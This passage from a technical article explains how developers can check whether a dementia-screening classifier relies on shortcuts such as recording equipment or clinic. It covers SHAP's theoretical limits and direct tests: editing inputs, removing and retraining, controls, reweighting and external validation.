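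The problem disappears if the background data come from real patients. If those patients recall six words on average, the SHAP value is -0.5 whichever way the score is recorded. Developers of a screening classifier can therefore avoid it more easily than researchers who compare photographs with a black image.

A more important difference between tables and images is that a classifier can ignore a table feature, such as "clinic", entirely. Exact interventional SHAP then gives that feature a value of zero, however much it varies. A network can't ignore a watermark so easily, because the same pixels also show part of the animal. The closest equivalent in the Hong Kong dementia classifier is the recall score, which depends on both the person's memory and transcription errors. The watermark results are therefore most relevant to shortcuts that affect the value of a disease marker.

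False alarms can still occur with tabular data. In the tumour study by González, for example, gene names received no more SHAP credit than they did in models retrained on shuffled data. Only the type of HLA, a molecule that displays protein fragments to the immune system, received more. It did so in six different kinds of model, and every model did worse without it.

The models had about six protein fragments per HLA type to learn from, but barely more than one per gene. In a clinical table, a feature that records the examiner could cause a similar false alarm if most examiners saw only a few participants.

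*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) describes another test for false alarms on tabular data. Researchers train a model on data that include irrelevant features, then replace one of those features with a noisy copy of the correct answer at test time. The model never learned to use the copy, so the explanation should assign it no importance. Exact interventional SHAP should pass if the model ignores the feature. Conditional SHAP could easily fail, because the copy is correlated with features the model uses.

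The way developers record a feature can also hide a shortcut. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary choices, such as how to group ages into bands or encode race, can change a feature's SHAP importance. They warn that someone could use this to conceal discrimination. Developers could also hide a shortcut by accident if they record ten clinics as ten yes-or-no features, each with low SHAP importance. Adding up these features' signed SHAP values for each patient, as in group SHAP, would show their combined influence.

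### What one patient's SHAP value can't show

Even with a good background and a sensible encoding, a SHAP value may not show how a patient's predicted risk would respond to a small change, such as the transcript missing one more word. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, if the model is flexible enough, using SHAP to predict such responses can be no better than guessing.

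Their theorem applies to any attribution method with two properties:

- It is complete if it obeys the sum rule, with the average output for the background data as the starting point.
- It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function and its own values.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Together, these determine the attribution of feature j in any model that is a sum of separate functions:

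$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

Here $f_j$ is the feature's function, $x_j$ is the patient's value, and the last term is the function's average over the background data. The formula uses the function's value at $x_j$ but not its slope there. We can therefore choose any behaviour near $x_j$ and still produce any desired attribution by changing the function further away, which changes its average.

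Four invented classifiers show how this works. Each uses only the number of words a person recalls. The patient recalls five words and the single reference person recalls ten, so each classifier's SHAP value is its output for five words minus its output for ten.

| Classifier | Log-odds, 4 words | 5 words (patient) | 6 words | 10 words (reference) | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: risk falls steadily | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0 | 2.0 |
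| B: flat near the patient | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| C: risk rises near the patient, then falls | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.0 |
| D: risk falls near the patient, then rises | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0 |

If the transcript missed one of the patient's words, the predicted risk would rise with A, stay the same with B and fall with C, but recall has a SHAP value of 2.0 in all three. A and D respond identically to inputs close to the patient's, but recall has a SHAP value of zero in D.

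No rule based only on the SHAP value can distinguish A from B. Bilodeau and colleagues express the general result as a limit on any such rule:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity here is the lowest probability that the rule flags a model, across all models that respond to a small change. Specificity is the lowest probability that it clears a model, across all models that don't. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit. A rule guaranteed to flag 90% of responsive models can't be guaranteed to clear more than 10% of the others.

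These are worst cases, so the theorem doesn't show how often SHAP misleads in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a simple family of curves with a randomly chosen coefficient. For a suitable background, the attribution's sign gave the wrong local direction at least a quarter of the time.

They then tested neural networks on five tabular datasets, covering wine, credit, chess, bacterial proteins and shellfish, and on three image datasets. They varied each feature by up to 10% of its range and measured how much the output changed. For most datasets, the size of the SHAP values identified the features with the largest effects little better than guessing would. Simpler methods that examine only the area around an input did better on some of the tabular datasets. None of the datasets was clinical and the researchers planted no shortcuts, so the results concern local sensitivity, not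 whether SHAP detects learned shortcuts.

### Where the theorem doesn't apply

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models. If the developers know that classifier A is linear, they can divide its SHAP value of 2.0 by the five-word difference between the patient and the reference to find that each lost word adds 0.4 to the log-odds. This works for any patient whose score differs from the background average.

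This calculation would not work for the Hong Kong SVM because its boundary is curved. The theorem's exact conditions require functions with sharp corners. The SVM's output is too smooth to meet them, but it can come close to shapes like B and C. Bilodeau and colleagues proved the result only for interventional SHAP, though they expect something similar for conditional SHAP.

The theorem is less of a problem for a ranking, because a ranking covers many patients. Suppose classifier D's output keeps falling to 1.2 at seven words before it rises again. A patient who recalls seven words then gets a SHAP value of -0.8, even though the original patient got zero. The ranking would fail to show D's use of recall only if the SHAP values were close to zero for nearly everyone.

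A plot of SHAP values against recall scores for many patients would also distinguish all four classifiers. When a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, this plot has the same shape as the feature's function, shifted up or down. Interactions between features blur the shape, but a non-zero exact interventional SHAP value still proves the model's output depends on the feature somewhere.

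The ranking can therefore support the claim that a classifier uses delayed recall. A waterfall plot for one patient can't show whether a single missing word would change that patient's result, but running the classifier again with the altered score can.

### The shortcuts SHAP finds best

SHAP is most likely to expose a shortcut that has its own feature, a strong effect on the output and different values in the background data. It also helps if the feature has a name that clinicians would question, such as the clinic or the recording device. A weak shortcut, or one spread over several features, is easier to miss.

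A shortcut inside a marker can even make the ranking look better. As an invented example, suppose a study has equal numbers of healthy people, who each recall seven words, and affected people, who each recall three. If a classifier subtracts 0.5 from the log-odds for each word recalled, the mean absolute SHAP value of recall is 1.0. If poor recordings then remove one word from every affected person's score, that mean rises to 1.25, so the recording problem makes the bar for memory longer.

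Developers can measure how well the check would work by planting shortcuts in their own data. The Hong Kong team could add a made-up clinic feature that matches the label for 75% of participants, retrain the classifier and see whether the feature ranks above a threshold they set in advance, such as the rank of picture naming. Repeating this with many random versions of the feature would give a detection rate, and shuffling the feature before each retraining would give a false alarm rate. The team could also weaken the link between the feature and the label to find the weakest shortcut that the check would usually detect.

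Suppose the check flags the made-up clinic in 90 of 100 planted versions and 5 of 100 shuffled ones. If the developers initially think there is a 50% chance that their classifier has a real shortcut of this kind and strength, a ranking with no flag lowers it to about 10%:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.10}{0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.10$$

The team could run the same test on a shortcut inside recall by removing words from affected participants' scores and recalculating the features derived from those scores. If the check flagged 5 of 100 altered versions and 5 of 100 unaltered ones, an unflagged ranking would leave the chance of such a shortcut unchanged at 50%.

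## Testing reliance directly, and reporting the result

Developers can test a classifier's reliance on its inputs directly instead of inferring it from the SHAP ranking. They can change the inputs, remove them or break their link to the diagnosis, and then measure the effect. The quickest of these tests takes minutes, while the most demanding requires a new group of patients.

A hypothetical study shows what the tests add. It has equal numbers of affected and healthy people, tested at two sites that use different models of recorder. The first site tested 75% of the affected people and 25% of the healthy ones. The classifier is a logistic regression whose inputs are a delayed recall score, a picture naming score and three measures of recording quality (hiss, volume and the highest pitch the recorder picks up). These three measures depend only on the recorder, so they carry the same information,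 and the regression splits its weight evenly among them. On average, affected people score 1.5 standard deviations worse than healthy people on recall and 0.5 worse on naming. Within each group, the scores are normally distributed and independent of each other and of the recorder.

| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP value (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| Delayed recall | 1.52 |
| Picture naming | 0.41 |
| Each recording measure | 0.37 |

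The ranking looks reassuring because both markers are above every recording measure. Group SHAP would give the recording measures a total of 1.10, but only if the developers had thought to group them.

### Changing a feature and counting changed decisions

The quickest test is to edit an input, run the trained classifier again and count how many people cross the threshold for referral. Developers should choose the size of the edit beforehand, based on how much the feature varies in practice. For the word list in the Hong Kong study, a one-word edit is realistic because a transcript can easily miss a word.

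In the invented study, the developers could replace one recorder's values with the other's and leave the test scores unchanged. Changing all three recording measures together reverses 39% of the decisions at a threshold of 50% risk, while changing only one reverses about 11%. The developers could therefore have found the shortcut within minutes if someone had suspected the recorder.

Any feature that depends on the edited one has to change with it. If the Hong Kong team removed a word from both recall counts, it would also have to recalculate the standardised scores and perhaps the clustering counts. Otherwise it would be testing the classifier on combinations of scores that no real person could have. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in images of tissue, where covering part of a slide with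 a solid colour creates something that isn't tissue and distorts the result.

The team could test the effect of schooling with two edits. Changing only the years of education would show the classifier's direct response to that input. Recalculating the standardised recall scores as well would show how the prediction differs for a more educated person who recalls the same number of words. The second edit is closer to the clinical question, and it could shift the prediction in the opposite direction from the first.

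Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated querying. They argue that running a model many times can answer a developer's precise question about its behaviour better than an attribution method can.

A changed decision shows that the classifier relies on a feature, but not whether it should. Innani and colleagues call the first question "causal validity" (whether changing a feature changes the prediction) and the second "causability" (whether the explanation makes clinical sense to an expert). Editing the recall score also can't show whether a low score came from poor memory or a poor transcript. To find out, developers would have to intervene earlier, for example by adding noise to some recordings and asking someone to transcribe and score them again.

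The number of changed decisions also depends on how many people's outputs are close to the threshold, so developers should report the average change in the output too. If no decisions change among 68 people, the true rate could still be as high as about 4%.

### Removing a group and retraining

In a removal test, developers delete a group of features, retrain the classifier with the same settings and compare the AUROC on the same held-out people. The invented study gives these results in a large test set:

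| Features removed before retraining | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.91 |
| Delayed recall | 0.80 |
| Picture naming | 0.91 |
| One recording measure | 0.91 |
| All three recording measures | 0.87 |

Removing one of the three recording measures does not reduce performance, because the retrained regression shifts its weight to the other two. The original regression did use that measure, as the 11% of changed decisions showed. A removal test therefore measures the information that only the removed group provides, not how much the original classifier used that group. Two good memory tests could each appear worthless if developers removed them one at a time.

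This difference explains an apparent contradiction in González's tumour study, where gene names received most of the SHAP value in some models even though every model could do without them. Removing the names showed that the other features held enough information without them, but SHAP was still right about the models where it ranked the names first, because those models did use them. In tree-based models, the names received at most 3.7% of the SHAP value.

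Small test sets make removal tests hard to interpret. The Hong Kong test set has only 25 affected and 43 healthy people, so an AUROC of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±0.10, while removing the recording measures lowers the AUROC by only 0.04. Cross-validated predictions for all 402 participants would narrow the interval to about ±0.04. Testing the classifiers with and without these measures on the same people usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference. Developers should also repeat the comparison over several random splits.

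### Training on the suspected shortcut alone

Developers can also train a classifier on only the suspected shortcut. If this classifier predicts the diagnosis better than chance, other models could learn the shortcut. In the invented study, a classifier trained on the recording measures alone reaches an AUROC of 0.75.

The best-known example in dementia research is *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, in which Liu, Feng and colleagues tried to detect the disease from silence. They took one recording per person from the Pitt corpus, a widely used collection of English recordings in which people describe a picture, so that nobody appeared in both the training and the test data. They then joined the silences in each recording into one piece and trained wav2vec 2.0, a neural network that had already learned general features of speech, on the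 first 35 seconds.

For comparison, they ran the same test on Mandarin recordings of the same picture task, and on ADReSS and ADReSSo. ADReSS and ADReSSo are smaller datasets that the organisers of research competitions made from Pitt recordings after removing noise and evening out the volume. The table gives each network's accuracy.

| Recordings | Whole recording | Participant's speech only | Silence only |
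|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 90.3% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, after Liu and colleagues removed noise | 82.0% | 77.4% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin | 81.0% | 73.5% | 57.3% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | Not tested | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | Not tested | 61.3% |

In the original Pitt recordings, silence predicted the diagnosis better than speech did. After Liu and colleagues removed steady background noise and evened out the volume, accuracy on silence fell to 63.1%, about the same as calling everyone affected, since 168 of the 267 people had the disease. Noise removal may not always be so thorough. In ADReSSo, accuracy on silence was still 61.3%, while calling everyone affected would be right about 51% of the time.

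A network trained only on silence shows that the shortcut exists, but not that a network trained on speech would use it. In another experiment, which came closer to testing this, they trained a network only on participants' speech and tested it only on interviewers' speech. It still classified 83.1% of the participants correctly, compared with 64.1% in the Mandarin data. The network had apparently learned something present in both people's speech, most likely the sound of the recording.

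Silence can contain clinical information too, because people with dementia often pause to search for words. In *Recognizing Dementia from Neuropsychological Tests with State Space Models* (2025), adding silences to speech improved the AUROC by 10–15% when the model sorted people into two groups. Pauses probably don't explain the Pitt result, though, because joining the silences hid the length of each pause, and removing background noise would not have eliminated the effect of pausing. The same study found that interviewers' speech alone was nearly as informative as participants' speech, possibly because interviewers unconsciously behave differently with impaired people. Good performance on an interviewer's voice could therefore come from the interviewer's behaviour as well as the equipment.

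### When the ranking improves but the shortcut remains

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, repeated the silence test on five other collections of clinical speech, none of them about dementia. One of these, TORGO, has recordings of 15 people, seven of whom have dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control. Measures of loudness had the largest Shapley values for TORGO, which was suspicious because loudness depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker.

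After they evened out the loudness and retrained the classifier, the highest-ranked features were variations in vocal resonance and in the sound spectrum, which look much more like signs of a speech disorder. The classifier's F1 score was 0.83 on full recordings, but a classifier given only silence, with the same loudness correction, scored 0.92. The correction had made the ranking more plausible without removing the information in the silence.

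The exact scores are uncertain because the test set, a fifth of the 15 speakers, contains only three people. On interviews with people who may have depression, silence gave F1 scores of 0.66 to 0.74 before noise removal, but labelling everyone as not depressed would score about 0.66, so these results are also weaker than they look. The evidence that a recording's origin can be detected is clearer in speech from people who stutter. Jouaiti and Ma predicted where each of these recordings took place, and silence alone gave an F1 score of up to 0.89.

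### Whether the features reveal the shortcut

A classifier can't exploit a factor that doesn't affect any of its inputs, even if that factor predicts the diagnosis. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, therefore measure two things for each suspected factor. "Utility" is how much the factor reveals about the label, and "detectability" is how well a model can work out the factor from the inputs. Their tool, G-AUDIT, developed at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, checks a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it.

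In 25,331 images of skin lesions, the year of collection and the image's height and width scored highest on the two measures together, probably because they reflect the camera or clinic. A patient's sex and skin colour revealed almost nothing about whether a lesion was malignant. The researchers also audited a table of 40 features from 34,386 intensive care patients. Some of the most detectable factors there were whether particular measurements were missing.

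Testing detectability would help find shortcuts inside a recall score. The Hong Kong team could try to predict the clinic or examiner from the 21 features, even though neither is an input. They would need to do this separately for affected and healthy people, as Drenkow and colleagues recommend when the disease influences the inputs, because otherwise a model could predict the clinic from signs of dementia alone. If the clinic can be predicted from healthy people's scores, either the clinics test people differently or their healthy participants differ.

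A factor that scores high on both measures is worth investigating, but clinicians still have to judge whether it is a legitimate predictor. G-AUDIT can't show which factors a particular classifier uses.

### Running controls on the whole procedure

Controls show whether the procedure detects real problems and whether it reports false ones. Each control should go through every step, including training, SHAP and any review by clinicians.

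Developers can shuffle the diagnoses among the training participants, so that no feature has a real link to the label, then retrain the model and repeat the process several times. The average AUROC on held-out people should be close to 0.5. A higher average suggests a leak, such as recordings of the same person in both the training and the test data. A single run isn't enough with a test set of 68, because its AUROC could fall anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.64 by chance. The SHAP rankings from these runs also show how convincing a ranking can look when the model has learned only noise.

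As another control, developers can keep the real diagnoses and add a column of random numbers as a feature. Like the shuffled column in González's study, this column sets a minimum SHAP value that real features should exceed. It should resemble the feature under test, so if that feature names one of 20 examiners, developers should randomly assign each record one of 20 made-up examiners.

The remaining control is a planted shortcut, such as the made-up clinic feature. Developers should run both SHAP and the direct tests on it. If the removal test detects the shortcut but the SHAP ranking does not, they can trust the removal test over SHAP for shortcuts of that kind.

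*ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts in the internal representations of medical imaging models, shows why both kinds of control matter. Its developers ran 12 detection methods on synthetic data, and three reported a shortcut even when the data contained none. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated these false alarms, but it would also have missed the weakest planted shortcut, which only five methods detected.

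### Breaking the link between shortcut and diagnosis

The most informative test uses data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the diagnosis. The invented classifier would face this test at a new hospital that used each recorder model equally often for affected and healthy people. The last column of the table shows an even less favourable hospital, where the original imbalance is reversed.

| Classifier | AUROC in the study | AUROC at the new hospital | AUROC with the imbalance reversed |
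|---|---|---|---|
| All five features | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Recall and naming only | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Recording measures only | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The full classifier's performance drops by 0.09 at the new hospital, while the performance of the version without the recording measures does not drop. Recall and naming therefore work as well there as they did in the study, and the recorder accounts for the whole loss. Delayed recall still has by far the largest SHAP value in the full classifier.

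The loss is about twice what the removal test suggested. Removing the recording measures only gives the classifier less information. At the new hospital, the classifier still receives those measures, and they push its predictions up or down for reasons unrelated to disease.

Without the second row, the cause would be unclear. A new hospital may have milder cases, older patients or a different dialect, and any of these could lower the AUROC. A good result isn't conclusive either, since the new hospital could have the same shortcut.

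### Approximating a new hospital with existing data

Developers can often estimate the effect of a known shortcut before they have data from a new hospital. In the invented study, they could weight each affected person by 2/3 at the first site and 2 at the second, and each healthy person by 2 at the first site and 2/3 at the second. Each site would then account for half of the weighted total in both groups. With these weights, the full classifier's AUROC on the original test data is 0.82, the same as at the new hospital. Using the weights during training would also keep the regression from relying on the recorder.

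Weighting works only if the developers recorded the site and if both sites tested some affected and some healthy people. If every affected person came from the first site, no weights could separate site from disease. Uneven weights also make the estimate less precise, in this example by about as much as losing a quarter of the participants would.

Matching is a simpler alternative, where developers select affected and healthy people who are similar in age, schooling or site. It can discard a lot of data. For example, ADReSS, which is matched for age and sex, has 156 of the 552 recordings in the Pitt corpus. Neither matching nor weighting can correct for a shortcut that nobody recorded.

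### What happens on outside data

Results on internal and outside data can differ widely. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* covers 13 clinical datasets with 207,487 patients, including X-rays, heart tracings and hospital discharge summaries. The usual tests overestimated accuracy on outside data by an average of 20%, which the researchers attribute to hidden shortcuts. They also estimated the strength of the shortcuts from the original data and used it to predict performance on outside data to within an average of 4%.

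An outside test can also show that an apparent solution, such as removing noise from the Pitt recordings, makes a model perform worse on new data. In *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) trained models on the original recordings and on several cleaned versions, then tested them on the Lu corpus, a separate collection with the same picture task. Models trained on cleaned recordings often did better on the Pitt data but worse on Lu. The best result, an average F1 score of 0.74 over the two groups, came from training on the original recordings. Cleaning the training and test recordings in the same way helped but did not close the gap.

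This complicates the explanation based on silence. A model trained on the noisy recordings probably learned something besides Pitt's background noise, since it also worked on a separate collection. Noise removal may also damage useful parts of the speech. However, Lu has only 56 recordings, so a score of 0.74 is uncertain by about 0.11 in either direction, and some of the differences between models could be due to chance.

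### Varying the strength of the shortcut

Some suspected shortcuts are also real risk factors. Age is the most obvious example in dementia, so removing its influence completely could make a classifier worse. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) developed a method for such cases. They trained 125 versions of a neural network to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, pushing each version to store more or less information about age. They then checked whether the versions that stored more also had larger differences in error rates between age groups.

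In the original data, the correlation between stored age information and unfairness was weak (0.22). It rose to 0.67 when the researchers selected training patients so that those with fluid were about 11 years older on average than those without. When they balanced the ages, they found no significant correlation.

Brown and colleagues also showed that finding a factor inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. They could estimate a patient's age about equally well, to within roughly nine years, from networks trained on balanced data and networks trained on the biased data. Yet performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in the first group and 47% in the second. In a separate skin disease model, performance on acne varied greatly with age, but changing the amount of stored age information had no consistent effect, so the cause was apparently something other than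 an age shortcut.

The Hong Kong SVM has no internal layers that could be trained to encode more or less information about age. Instead, the team could train several versions on samples with different age gaps between affected and healthy people, then test them all on the same group. If errors for older or younger people increase as the gap widens, age is probably acting as a shortcut.

Drenkow and colleagues use a related method to estimate the worst case. They plant an artificial feature with a chosen link to the label, train a model, then reverse the link in the test data, as in the last column of the invented hospital table. For some real factors in their skin and intensive care data, reversing an equally strong planted link lowered the AUROC by about 0.2. The real loss would usually be smaller, because models can detect a planted feature perfectly and a new hospital rarely reverses a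 link completely.

### What the Hong Kong team could test now

Kang and colleagues could run most of these tests with the data they describe. They have the participants' ages, schooling, recordings and human test scores, but they don't mention the site, recorder or examiner for each session when describing the data.

| Test | Possible with the present data | Additional data needed |
|---|---|---|
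| Change inputs | Remove a word from both recall counts; change schooling with and without updating the standardised scores | None |
| Remove and retrain | Remove the word list, schooling or any MoCA task | None |
| Shortcut alone | Predict the label from age and schooling, from the automated system's scoring errors, or from silence in the recordings | Site, recorder and examiner |
| Controls | Shuffle labels, add random features, plant shortcuts | None |
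| Break the link | Match or weight participants by age and schooling | Site records, and patients from another clinic |

The scoring-error test would be especially easy. For each task, the team would subtract the human score from the automated one and train a classifier on the differences alone. If the classifier could predict the label, the automated scoring errors would differ between the two groups.

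The team may also have enough data to compare false alarm rates at different levels of schooling, which the test set is too small to allow. The wider study includes 536 cognitively normal people whose MoCA scores the team used to compare ways of setting norms. The classifier needs only scores and schooling, so the team could run it on these people without transcripts if clinicians' scores for the individual tasks and the word list are available. The team would have to exclude anyone who was in the training set. This would not replace a test in another clinic, because these people took part in the same study.

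### What to report

Two guidelines cover the prediction model itself. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, lists what authors should report about their participants, predictors, outcome and results, including any steps taken to blind outcome assessors to the predictors. PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps reviewers judge the risk of bias in the same areas. Both are relevant to label circularity, which can't be fixed by changing SHAP's settings.

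A SHAP check needs some further details. Sarpong and Commey organise the assumptions behind attribution methods into five choices, two of which are central to SHAP: how the method represents an unknown feature, and what it compares the patient with. Adding the direct tests gives a list that would fit on one page:

- Model: its type, settings and complete list of inputs, including background information such as schooling.
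- Explainer: its name and version, whether it computes interventional or conditional SHAP, the number of samples, and any limit on the number of features.
- Background data: who the reference patients are, how many there are, and which sites and devices they represent.
- Scale: log-odds, probability or the model's raw score, and any feature whose rank depends on this choice.
- Groups: which features the developers combined, and whether they decided this before seeing the SHAP values.
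- Seeds: how many times they retrained the model, what they varied, and how often important features changed places.
- Intervals: the uncertainty in the ranks and in every change in AUROC, with the number of affected and healthy people.
- Expectations: the original table of markers, possible shortcuts and expected directions, with its date.
- Failed predictions: every result that contradicted the table, and which of the proposed explanations the developers tested.
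- Direct tests: the procedure and result of each test, including the controls, and the tests they could not run because they lacked the data.
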